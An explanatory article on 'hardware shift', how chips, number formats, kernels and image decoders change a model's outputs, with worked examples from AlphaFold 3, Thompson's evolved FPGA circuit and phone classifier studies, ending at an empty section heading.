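# When a change of hardware changes what a learned system does, and how to test for it before deployment

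## What the hardware contributes to a model's output

A trained model consists of a list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. The machine that runs the model carries out this recipe with a limited number of digits, in a particular order and at a particular speed, and all of these can affect the output. Engineers usually treat the weights and recipe together as a fixed mathematical function, however, and so expect the same input to give the same output on any machine. Hardware shift is a change in a system's behaviour that comes from its computing environment while its inputs and task stay the same. The computing environment is everything that executes the model: the chip, the number format, the compiler, the software libraries, the batch size (how many inputs the machine handles at once), the number of chips and their speed.

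An idealised model can be written as f(x), where x is the input. When the model runs, its output can also depend on the computing environment h, so we write it as f(x; h). Hardware shift occurs when a change in h changes the system's behaviour while x stays the same.

AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structures of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them, generates five candidate structures for each input and random seed and ranks the one with the best confidence score first. In *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, Pazienza (2026) ran it with identical inputs, weights, seeds and settings on two generations of Google's TPU, an accelerator chip for machine learning. Changing the TPU put a different candidate first in 18.0% of 300 predictions. Recompiling the program on either TPU never changed which candidate came first. The compiler version and precision settings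 were the same on both chips, but the compiler generates different code for each, so the 18.0% is the combined effect of the chip and its code.

The more familiar worry about a deployed model is distribution shift, in which the data change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. The distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but the correct label for any given image stays the same. In label shift, the proportion of each label changes, as when a disease becomes more common. The data can also change because somebody collects them differently. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) separates changes in the population from changes in the pipeline that turns the population into a model's input features. In all of these cases, h can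 stay unchanged.

A tester can check the effect of a hardware change by running the same thousand images through the old computer and then the new one, and comparing the answers item by item. The tester doesn't need to know which answers are correct. A change in the inputs doesn't allow this comparison, because street scenes recorded at night have no matching daytime images. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) listed changes of computing hardware separately from distribution shift, and recommended tests on the hardware that the deployed system will use.

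The inputs must be identical, and it is easy to change them by accident. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared language models on several graphics processors (GPUs) and found that one model's prompt template silently inserts the current date. Runs before and after midnight therefore had different inputs. This alone produced apparent differences between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts, in a comparison that otherwise showed none.

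There are five routes by which h can act on the output:

- Rounding. The number format limits how many digits survive each step. Quantization, which stores or computes a model's numbers with fewer bits, accepts coarser rounding on purpose.
- Reduction order. Most of a model's arithmetic consists of long sums, and the order of the additions affects how they round.
- Faulty or undefined operations. A library may contain a bug, or two platforms may treat a case that no standard covers in different ways. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared 87,840 models that ran on every platform under test, and found outputs that deviated from the baseline for 0.2% of them on AMD hardware and 14.1% on Macs. One cause was an operation that gave wrong results in a single padding mode.
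- Timing. A correct answer can arrive too late to be useful, for example in a vehicle.
- Physical differences between chips. Two chips of the same design are never quite the same object, and an occasional one is defective.

Rounding and reduction order are at work in every run of every model, including runs on hardware with nothing wrong with it.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store fractional numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains the format using decimal numbers with three digits and an exponent. This format can store 3,450 exactly as 3.45 × 10³ and 0.486 exactly as 4.86 × 10⁻¹. But the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, which needs five digits, so the computer stores 1.25 × 10³ and loses the remaining 3.4.

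The relative error of one such step is small. *CertiSum* (2026) writes the computed sum of a and b as

fl(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

where u depends only on the number format. Three formats matter most for current models. The 32-bit format fp32 stores 23 binary digits after the leading one. The 16-bit format fp16 stores 10. The other 16-bit format, bf16, stores only 7 and spends the bits it saves on a wider range of exponents. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, put u at about 0.0039 for bf16 and 0.00049 for fp16, a factor of eight.

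In exact arithmetic, the way the terms of a sum are grouped doesn't affect the result, but with rounding it can. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives a small example in a 4-bit format whose only positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

In (0.5 + 0.5) + 2, the sum in brackets is 1 and the total is 3. The format can represent both numbers, so no rounding takes place.

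If the sum is instead grouped as 0.5 + (0.5 + 2), the bracket gives 2.5, which the format cannot represent. That is exactly halfway between 2 and 3, and the usual rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0, which is 2. Adding the other 0.5 gives 2.5 again, which also rounds to 2, so the answer is 2 and both 0.5s are lost to rounding.

Wider number formats lose less to rounding at each step, but the order of addition can still change the result. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives) in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

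### Why two chips add in different orders

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying matrices, and each number in the product is a sum, often of thousands of terms. The order in which the terms are added is called the reduction order. A kernel is a small program that carries out an operation such as matrix multiplication on an accelerator. Vendors' libraries contain many kernels for the same multiplication, each with its own reduction order.

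Kernels use different reduction orders for speed. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a matrix product with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns is divided into 64 square tiles of 128 by 128, and one processor core computes each whole tile. This works well on a chip with 64 cores but would leave half the cores idle on a chip with 128. A fast kernel for the larger chip therefore splits each long sum into sections, gives them to different cores and adds up the partial results, which changes the reduction order. A small batch has much the same effect because it produces fewer tiles. This is why most inference software lacks batch invariance, the property that a result does not depend on how many other requests share the machine.

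Libraries usually pick a kernel by built-in rules that take account of the chip and the shape of the matrices. Some software autotunes instead, which means it times several candidates on the local machine and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran one such search on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. The selected configuration was the same on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the selection for 1 of the 9, because small variations in timing can change which of two nearly equal candidates measures fastest.

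Something similar happens on ordinary processors. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) describes how software detects the processor's features at run time and selects its code accordingly, and how the number of values the processor handles in one instruction affects how the sum is grouped.

Software controls only part of the order in which a GPU adds numbers. Modern NVIDIA GPUs multiply small blocks of numbers in dedicated units called tensor cores, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that software decides how to chain these blocks together but cannot change the order of addition inside one. Tensor cores also differ between GPU generations. According to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025), the A100 keeps one more bit than the older V100 when it lines up numbers for addition, so the two can round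 the same short sum differently.

Default settings add another, larger difference. Pazienza found that when AlphaFold 3's code multiplies fp32 matrices without specifying a precision, TPUs compute the product with 8 significant bits, GPUs with 11 and the CPU with the full 24.

Cooper and colleagues measured the differences that come from kernels alone by sending identical inputs through NVIDIA's own fp32 kernels on three GPUs, in seven test cases. In every case, at least two of the GPUs produced different bits. Where a pair of GPUs disagreed, between 88% and 99% of the output numbers differed, but the largest difference was about five millionths of the output's scale.

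The computation is still deterministic. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same pair of matrices 1,000 times on one GPU and got identical bits every time. Some kernels perform operations in an order that depends on which core finishes first, but the ordinary forward pass of a language model does not use them.

### Margins and flips

A classifier or a language model ends its computation by giving every possible answer a raw score, called a logit. A language model's possible answers are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding, the usual setting for repeatable text, picks the token with the highest logit. The margin is the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. A flip occurs when the same input gets different answers in two computing environments.

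Suppose the two leading tokens would have logits of 10.00 and 9.97 in exact arithmetic. With 7 stored binary digits, bf16 divides the range from 8 to 16 into 128 equal steps of 0.0625. 9.97 falls between 9.9375 and 10.00 and is slightly closer to 10.00, so both logits become 10.00. The program then breaks the tie with a rule unrelated to language, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary list. In fp16 the steps are eight times finer, so 9.97 becomes 9.96875 and the program picks the token with 10.00. If the other token comes first in the list, the two formats produce different tokens.

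Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured this grid while running Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on one GPU. They increased the batch size from 1 to 32 and recorded how the margin changed at 32,640 next-token choices. The smallest nonzero change matched the spacing of the format each time.

| Format | Stored binary digits | Spacing between 8 and 16 | 9.97 becomes | Flips in 32,640 choices (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty) |
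|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 10.00 | 320 |
| fp16 | 10 | 0.0078125 | 9.96875 | 45 |
| fp32 | 23 | about 0.000001 | 9.9700003 | 0 |

An exact tie is only one way to get a flip. Du and colleagues give the general condition. Let z(v) be the logit of token v in the first environment, and Δz(v) the amount by which that logit changes in the second. Let v₁ be the original winner. Leaving ties aside, the winner changes if and only if some other token v satisfies

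Δz(v) − Δz(v₁) > z(v₁) − z(v).

The left-hand side is the change in the difference between the logits of v and v₁. The right-hand side is the lead that v₁ had over v, which is the margin when v is the runner-up. The proof is a rearrangement of "v now scores higher than v₁". If every logit rises by 0.5, the differences don't change and the answer stays the same. If the leader drops from 10.00 to 9.98 and the runner-up climbs from 9.97 to 9.99, the difference has changed by 0.04, which is more than the margin of 0.03, so the answer flips. If no logit moves by more than ε, no answer with a margin above 2ε can flip.

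Measured flips cluster at small margins. In a separate fp16 run, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw 62 flips in 32,640 choices, all of them among the 1,405 choices with a margin below 0.05. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Kumar R (2026) recorded where each output of another small model, Qwen3-0.6B in bf16, first departed from a reference. All 296 first departures were at positions with a margin of 0.375 or less, which made up 10.9% of all positions. That limit is six bf16 steps, and 99.9% of the bf16 margin changes in the other experiment, on another GPU, also fell within it. The agreement is encouraging, but both models are tiny and from the same family, and a larger model could well have a different limit.

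The size of the rounding error is a poor predictor of whether a model's output will change. Du and colleagues ran one model in bf16 and in fp16 on 100 mathematics problems, and 59 outputs differed. The error accumulated through the model's layers was about as large when the outputs agreed as when they differed. The margin did distinguish the two groups. In 30 of the 59 cases that differed, the bf16 margin was exactly zero at the step where the outputs diverged.

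Most rounding differences therefore change nothing that a user could see. About half of the margin changes that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured in the 16-bit formats were exactly zero, because the underlying error was smaller than one step and rounded away. Even in bf16, fewer than 1% of choices flipped. *Fuzzy PyTorch* (2026) disturbed the rounding in a speech model and found accuracy figures stable to about six digits. The underlying probabilities were less stable, but the final step of picking the largest one hid the variation. In AlphaFold 3, the reshuffled candidates were mostly near-copies of one another. Changing the platform switched the top-ranked structure between correct and incorrect in 3.3% to 3.7% of Pazienza's predictions, compared with about 10% when only the random seed changed.

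### How a small difference grows

Some systems contain parts that enlarge a rounding difference, and the large failures come from these.

A hard threshold can amplify small numerical differences between devices. In smooth arithmetic, a change in a quantity's last digit stays roughly that size, but when the program compares the quantity with a cut-off, the same change can turn a 0 into a 1. Picking the highest logit is a threshold of this kind at the very end of the computation. Spiking neural networks have thresholds throughout, since each unit sends out a pulse only when its accumulated input crosses a set level. *Learning Without Clocks* (2026) ran one trained spiking network on two NVIDIA GPUs, an A800 and a V100, with identical inputs and batch size. The prediction changed at one or more points in 11 of 99 clips. The paper gives the thresholds as the most likely cause, which is reasonable,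 although it did not test this explanation separately.

Feedback also amplifies small differences. Each token a language model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so after one token flips, the two runs are no longer working on the same text. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large model the same question 1,000 times under greedy decoding on a server with varying load. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave a birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and by the end there were 80 different texts. Of the 59 pairs of outputs that diverged in Du and colleagues' study, 24 differed in length, one of them by 236 tokens.

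Feedback also gives rare flips many chances to occur. The bf16 rate in the table is about 1% per token. If tokens were independent, the chance of at least one flip in 128 tokens would be 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or roughly 72%. Khan and Kumar R measured 69.3% for a batch of four at that length. A robot has the same kind of feedback, because each movement changes what its camera sees next.

Training can also amplify a difference and build it into the weights. *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a network trained with the same code, inputs and seed had a test score of −0.064 when trained on a machine with a V100 and +0.623 when trained on one with an H100. This result comes from one network and one seed, and the machines also differed in processor and memory, so the GPU may not be the whole cause.

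The effect is more systematic when training rewards whatever works on the machine used. Reinforcement learning for language models often uses two programs, one that generates answers and one that updates the weights based on the answers' scores. Marek and Ryabinin show that if the two compute slightly different probabilities, each update shifts the model slightly towards the generating program's version of it, even when every answer earns the same reward and there is nothing to learn. The error compounds because the two programs' probabilities differ again after the generating program receives the new weights.

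A procedure that tests variations on one machine and keeps the ones that score best has no step that distinguishes a general solution from one that depends on that machine. A circuit evolved on a single chip in 1996 is an extreme example, because it came to rely on the chip's physical peculiarities to work.

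## A circuit evolved on one chip, 1996

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a computer program to evolve a circuit on a real chip. The program varied the circuit at random, measured how well each version told two tones apart, and bred new versions from the best ones. Thompson reported in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that the final circuit did the task perfectly as far as he could see, but that it needed some parts of the chip that had no wire leading to the circuit's output.

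The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which becomes a different circuit each time a computer writes new settings into its memory. Thompson used a test version of the Xilinx XC6216, which has a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell can compute any logical function of two inputs and exchange signals with its four neighbours. It can also pass a signal from one neighbour to another while it computes something else. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, which takes 1,800 bits to configure fully, or 18 per cell. No combination of these bits can damage the chip, so the program could try any of them.

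The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. With a clock this would be easy, because the circuit could count ticks during each cycle of the input. Thompson provided no clock and no off-chip components that could act as a timer. A signal crosses one cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while a cycle of the slower wave lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long. According to Thompson, many people thought that 100 cells could not do it.

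### How the search worked

The program was a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits each. In each generation it tested all 50 on the chip and copied the best one unchanged into the next generation. It bred the other 49 from parents picked by rank, so the top circuit had on average twice as many offspring as the middle one. It combined two parents with a probability of 0.7, then flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

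For each test, the program reset the chip, loaded the string and played ten half-second tones in random order, five at 1 kHz and five at 10 kHz. Electronics outside the chip averaged the output voltage during each tone. The fitness score was the difference between the average output for the 1 kHz tones and the average for the 10 kHz tones, regardless of which was higher.

Thompson weighted the two averages in this score so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output scored zero. Such circuits are useless, but small effects in the measurement had given them a score slightly above zero, and the search had got stuck on them. An earlier version of the score, which checked only whether the output was above the voltage that counts as a logical 1, had failed because it gave no credit for small improvements.

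The final run lasted 5,000 generations. At 50 circuits per generation and five seconds per circuit, the tests alone come to about two weeks, and Thompson gives two to three weeks for the whole experiment. He watched the best circuit of each stage on an oscilloscope:

| Generation | Output for the 1 kHz tone | Output for the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant 5 V | constant 5 V |
| 220 | roughly a copy of the input | roughly a copy of the input |
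| 650 | high, with occasional low pulses | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | mostly high, irregular | mostly low, irregular |
| 2,800 | low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 5,000 | steady 0 V | steady 5 V |

By generation 3,500 only rare spikes remained, and these disappeared at around generation 4,100. The last 900 generations brought no visible change.

Some of the intermediate circuits' waveforms would have looked absurd to a digital designer. A logic gate is an amplifier made of a few transistors, and it behaves like a logic gate only if it has time to settle at fully on or fully off. Designers follow rules that guarantee this, usually by making everything wait for a clock signal. Thompson's program had no such rules. The final circuit has many feedback loops that no clock controls, and it used the digital chip as an analogue device.

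### Cells with no wire to the output

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He first traced every path of wires and cells that could lead to the output, which left only about half of the circuit. Next he wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1 and tested the circuit again. If the score fell, the program restored the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed and picked another. The tests were longer than those in the original search, but some cells had effects too small for them to detect. For those cells, Thompson watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

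Holding all but 32 of the cells constant at once did not affect the circuit's behaviour. But the first step had ruled out several of those 32 because no path led from them to the output. Holding one of these in the top left corner constant had a small effect, such as stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Doing the same to another, at the bottom right, disrupted the circuit severely. Two active signals passed through that cell on their way elsewhere, but no neighbour used the value the cell computed.

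Thompson suggested that these cells could affect the rest of the circuit through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Neighbouring cells share supply wiring, so when one switches and draws current, the voltage reaching the others can dip slightly and change how fast they respond. In electromagnetic coupling, a changing voltage on one wire disturbs a wire next to it. He didn't establish which was at work. Later analysis showed that the unwired cells lie on or next to the routes of signals whose delays are critical to the circuit, which fits either explanation. Attempts to simulate the circuit, and to rebuild it from separate small chips, never reproduced its behaviour, so its timing depends on some property of the FPGA that the circuit diagram leaves out.

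Engineers design a circuit by dividing it into parts, restricting how the parts can affect one another and ignoring any other interactions. Without these simplifications, designing it on paper would mean solving equations for the interactions between every piece of metal and silicon on the chip. Thompson's search did not need to simplify, because it measured the physical chip as a whole. A random mutation might change what an unconnected cell does and so delay a nearby signal by a fraction of a nanosecond. If the delay helped to separate the tones, the circuit's score would rise and the mutation would be more likely to survive, just as if it had improved the circuit through ordinary logic.

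### Temperature and a different corner of the chip

During the search, the chip's case was at 31°C, give or take 5 degrees. At 31.2°C, the finished circuit gave a steady 5 volts for frequencies above 4.5 kHz, a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz, and rapid pulses at frequencies in between. Both tones were therefore well inside the ranges where its output was steady.

Thompson heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When the chip was hot, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. When it was cold, the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range that the population was exposed to during the search. It has no clock, so its timing depends only on the physical behaviour of its components.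 Temperature affects that behaviour, so heating or cooling the chip changes the input frequency at which the output switches.

Thompson also loaded the final population into a completely different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The score of the circuit that had been fittest fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations of evolution there restored perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original corner, its fittest circuit got worse, but another one worked perfectly.

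These failures are fairly mild. A 7% loss suggests that most of what the circuit did relied on properties the two regions share, and that only the last part of its performance was tuned to one of them. But the nearly perfect substitute is less reassuring than it sounds, because Thompson could identify it only by testing the population in the new region. Anyone who had copied the single best circuit to many places would have had the 7% loss.

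### What happens on a second chip

Thompson asks in his paper whether the circuit would still work on another FPGA of the same type and gives reasons to doubt it, but his experiment uses another region of the same chip. Gordon and Bentley's review of the field, *On Evolvable Hardware*, states that the design was not portable to a different FPGA or to a different area of the same one. The circuit did perform worse when it was eventually tried on a second chip, but "not portable" is a strong description of the 7% loss in the second area.

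Popular retellings tend to be less careful. In a Hacker News comment, the user rkagerer puts the final circuit at 37 logic gates, where Thompson counted 32 cells, and calls it more compact than anything a human engineer would ever produce. Thompson claimed that it probably takes up much less silicon than a human design would, and added that a genius designer could always prove him wrong. rkagerer also says the circuit uses physical details specific to its own chip, but the unwired cells alone don't show this. Every XC6216 has shared supply wiring and closely spaced wires, so a circuit could depend on coupling through these and still work on every chip of the type. Only a test on other chips can show how much the circuit depends on the original one.

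Later experiments on other circuits did include such tests. At Bell Labs, Huelsbergen, Rietman and Slous (1999) evolved circuits on FPGAs that switch their output on and off at a chosen frequency. They report in *Evolving oscillators in silico* that the frequency depended on both the temperature and the piece of silicon, which they considered a drawback for conventional uses. Their circuits also reached the target by aliasing. They oscillated at a multiple of the intended frequency, which looks like the slower signal to equipment that samples it at intervals. The result therefore depended on the measuring equipment, which, like the chip, is part of the search's surroundings.

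Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon afterwards, and for many years manufacturers kept their configuration file formats secret, which made such experiments very difficult. The experiments became practical again after hobbyists decoded the format for the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a successful repeat of Thompson's tone experiment on that chip.

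Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) give the clearest comparison between chips in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, also using the iCE40. They first built an oscillator by hand from a simple chain of 96 cells and loaded it onto four chips of the same model. It ran at 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and loaded the best result onto three others. It produced no measurable output on two of them, and on the third it ran at about 30 kHz with a quite different signal.

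The evolved oscillator was also far more sensitive to temperature than Thompson's circuit. When Whitley and colleagues heated its home chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output fell to zero. After they refrigerated the chip to 7°C, it gave no output for several minutes, until it warmed up. It recovered its normal behaviour both times. These results come from a single evolved circuit, whose frequency wandered by up to 100 Hz from the target even on its home chip. Still, the chips differed by only about 6% when running the simple handmade design, and a difference of that size was evidently enough to stop the evolved circuit from working.

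### Testing every candidate on several chips

Thompson proposed to fix this by changing the test and keeping the search the same. He planned to use about ten FPGAs from separate production batches, as different from one another as possible. Each would run at a different temperature, with a range of supply voltages, and each candidate's score would depend on how well it worked under all these conditions. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. A configuration that relied on a peculiarity of one chip would do well on that chip but badly on the others, so it would score lower than one that worked under all the conditions.

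He later carried out a smaller version. Whitley and colleagues say that he called the apparatus the "Evolvatron", and they refer for it to Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*. According to Gordon and Bentley, he first listed the conditions that had affected the tone circuit:

- temperature and power supply
- variations in manufacture and packaging
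- surrounding electronics and the load on the output
- position on the chip

He then evolved the original experiment's final population further on five different FPGAs, which he kept at the limits of these conditions. In four out of five cases, the resulting circuits were somewhat robust across the whole range, although he had tested only the extremes during evolution.

This is encouraging, but five chips are a small sample, and one case in five fell short. Thompson had warned that success was uncertain because no search can expose a circuit to every combination of conditions. Gordon and Bentley add that varying the test cases doesn't always work. Julian Miller's experiments varied the inputs instead of the operating conditions, and the resulting circuits did not generalise.

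Evolving circuits in a simulator can cause the same problem as evolving them on a single chip. John Koza and colleagues evolved many analogue circuits in SPICE, a standard circuit simulator. Gordon and Bentley report that some could not be built because they relied on extremely high currents, which the simulator allowed. Adrian Stoica's group had the opposite problem, as their circuits worked on the hardware they evolved on but not always in simulation. Their solution resembled Thompson's. They tested some candidates of each generation on hardware and others in the simulator, so a circuit had to work in both to do well over time.

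Another approach is to rule out the dependence from the start. A Japanese group at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba evolved circuits in simulation but banned feedback loops. Without feedback, a circuit's final output doesn't depend on how fast each gate is, so it is the same in simulation and on any working chip, apart from a short delay. However, the ban also excludes any circuit like Thompson's, which needs feedback loops to amplify a tiny physical trace of each pulse's length into a steady output.

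Designers can also make several circuits, each suited to one set of conditions. The engineering magazine Tech Briefs describes an AND gate that was evolved for 27°C and gave a false response that grew as the temperature rose to 180°C. The researchers then evolved a second gate for 180°C and proposed covering a wide temperature range with a series of such circuits. Gordon and Bentley describe a commercial use of the same idea, in which an evolutionary search tunes each mobile phone filter after manufacture to correct for variations in its components. This lets the manufacturer use cheaper parts and discard fewer chips, but every chip sold needs its own search, or at least its own adjustment.

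### Neural networks on analogue chips

Engineers who put neural networks on analogue chips face the same choice. Thompson compared his approach to the analogue neural chips of Carver Mead, who built networks from the natural behaviour of semiconductor structures rather than making them imitate a chosen set of functions. In many analogue designs, each weight is a physical quantity, such as the electrical conductance of a component, and the chip adds products by combining currents. This saves energy, but no two chips hold exactly the same weights. Such variations don't affect the output of a digital chip unless the chip is defective.

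A simplified calculation shows what training on a single chip does. Let w* be the ideal value of a weight, and suppose chip 1 adds an error ε₁ to whatever value the engineer writes. Training on chip 1 will compensate for the error by settling on

w = w* − ε₁,

which makes the network perfect on that chip. On a second chip, with an error of ε₂, the effective weight is

w + ε₂ = w* + (ε₂ − ε₁).

If the errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the remaining error has variance 2σ². If the engineer had ignored chip 1 and written w*, the variance would have been σ². A network adapted perfectly to one chip is therefore worse on the next than a network that was never adapted.

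Training on n chips at once, with an equal penalty for squared errors on each, leads to w* minus the average of their errors. The variance on a new chip is then

σ²(1 + 1/n),

or 1.2σ² for five chips and 1.1σ² for ten. The first few chips bring most of the benefit, and no number of them gets the variance below σ².

Training across chips can also favour solutions in which the errors matter less. A network that needs an effective weight of 0.1 could use a single weight of 0.1, or it could subtract a weight of 9.9 from one of 10.0. On a perfect chip the two are equivalent. If each weight can be off by 2%, the single weight stays between 0.098 and 0.102, while the difference can fall anywhere between about −0.30 and +0.50. A search on one chip does not favour the first solution, but a search across many chips does, because the second fails on a large share of them.

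Collecting enough real chips is expensive, so engineers often simulate the variation between chips by adding new random errors to the weights at each training step. This works only as well as the simulated errors match the real ones. If real chips drift with temperature, or neighbouring components tend to err in the same direction, training with independent random errors won't prepare the network for it, and only a test on physical chips not used in training will reveal the problem.

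## The same model file on phones and small boards

Every working copy of a model on digital chips, unlike analogue ones, holds exactly the same weights, so an app developer might expect an image classifier to behave the same on every phone. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) tested this with five phones, including a Samsung Galaxy S10 and an iPhone XR, mounted in front of a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains. The screen showed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and an app on each phone photographed every picture from five angles. The researchers then ran the photos through MobileNetV2, a small classifier, using the same weights throughout, and checked its answers by hand.

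A picture counted as unstable if the classifier was right about at least one phone's photo of it and clearly wrong about another's. Pictures it got wrong on every phone didn't count, even if the wrong answers differed, because it is hard to say which of two wrong answers is more wrong. Accuracy was similar on all five phones, between 59% and 64%, but 14% to 17% of the pictures were unstable.

Some of this is ordinary camera noise. Cidon and colleagues took two photos of a water bottle a second apart, without touching the phone, and the classifier labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". But instability was much lower within one phone than between phones.

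### The same photographs on five phones

To measure the effect of the processors and operating systems, Cidon and colleagues wrote an app that classified existing photos from a public collection instead of photos taken by the phones. They ran it on another set of five phones, and only 0.64% of the results were unstable.

The phones fell into two groups. The Samsung, Google and Sony phones gave the same predictions with the same confidence, although the Samsung's processor came from a different manufacturer than the other two. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones agreed with each other but not with those three. The researchers suspected that the two groups decoded JPEG files differently, so they compared hashes of the loaded images. A hash is a short value computed from data, and it almost always changes if any bit of the data does. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones produced different hashes from the others,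 so the pixels already differed before the classifier ran.

When the researchers repeated the test with PNG files, none of the results were unstable. PNG stores exact pixel values, so phones that decode it correctly get the same picture. If the processors had caused the differences, changing the file format would not have removed them. This is strong evidence that JPEG decoding caused the instability, but it rules out the processors only for one small classifier running in one app.

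JPEG decoding can differ because the file stores each small block of the image as a mixture of wave patterns, which the decoder has to add up to get the pixels. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) reports that three widely used image libraries, OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg, produce different pixel values from the same file. Some libraries use a faster version of the wave calculation that slightly reduces image quality, and *SysNoise* (2023) adds that small errors in computing the cosine function also shift the result. Pixel values are whole numbers, so if one decoder computes 127.49 and another 127.51, the first stores 127 and the second 128.

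Libraries differ in how they decode and resize images, even when they nominally use the same resizing method. Some hardware decoders output a colour format called YUV, which software must convert to the RGB that most models expect, and the result is rarely identical to an image decoded straight to RGB. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* found that accuracy usually drops when the decoder differs from the one used in training.

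Whether any of this counts as hardware shift depends on what we count as the input. For the phone's owner it is the JPEG file, which two phones have treated differently, but the classifier's input x is the array of pixels, and that array has changed. The difference comes from the phones' JPEG decoders, so an engineer who blamed the processor would look for the fault in the wrong place. Shipping one decoder with the app would be a much easier fix.

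### What the cameras contributed

The remaining instability in the original experiment came mostly from how phones turn sensor readings into picture files. Cidon and colleagues used unprocessed photos from the Samsung and the iPhone to estimate the effect of each main part of this process separately.

When they saved these photos as JPEGs at three quality levels, accuracy stayed between 54.0% and 54.5%, but 7.6% of the photos were unstable. Saving them in four different formats (JPEG, PNG, WebP and HEIF) made 9.66% unstable. The largest effect came from image processing, the colour correction and noise reduction that a phone applies before saving a photo. Outsiders don't have full access to this step on phones, so the researchers substituted two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop. Switching between them made 14.11% of the photos unstable. That is close to the total for real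 phones, but it is only a rough guide because the two programs may differ more or less than two phones do. The percentages can't be added together, because the same photo can be unstable for several reasons.

Small differences in compression still affect newer models. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) tested models that take both images and text, using several JPEG quality settings that people can barely tell apart. It found that compression alone could change the ranking of models with similar scores, and it recommends lossless files for such tests.

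Cidon and colleagues also tried to make the classifier less sensitive to these differences. They trained it on pairs of images, x and x′, that showed the same thing with small variations, and added a second term to the usual training loss:

L = L₀(x) + α L_s(x, x′)

L₀ penalises wrong answers, L_s penalises different outputs for the two images, and α sets the balance between them. Ordinary fine-tuning on Samsung photos left 7.22% of results unstable between the Samsung and the iPhone. Pairing each Samsung photo with its iPhone counterpart reduced this to 3.91%, and using only ten iPhone photos per class gave 4.22%. Random changes to colour, brightness and compression, which need no photos from the second phone, gave 4.52% with a slightly different version of L_s. The paper's headline 75% reduction seems to be measured against the classifier before any fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning,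 the best method reduced instability by about 46%.

### Two iPhones with different models

Phones can also behave differently because they run different models. In the Apple developer forum thread *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly between iPhone 16 and iPhone 17 Pro Max*, a developer reports running the same 50 cases through the same app on these two phones, both with the same test version of iOS 27. The iPhone 16 completed 30 cases and the iPhone 17 Pro Max completed 49. The model on the iPhone 16 made 222 requests to other software, compared with 67 on the newer phone, and some runs failed because these requests filled its context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

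An Apple employee replied that iOS 27 loads a model with 3 billion parameters on the iPhone 16 and one with 20 billion on the 17 Pro Max. The developer then found that the larger model could also hold about twice as much text. The app requested "the system's language model", which is a different set of weights on each phone. The software can report which version it is using, so an app can check this before anyone compares the chips.

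### One language model on a Mac and a drone board

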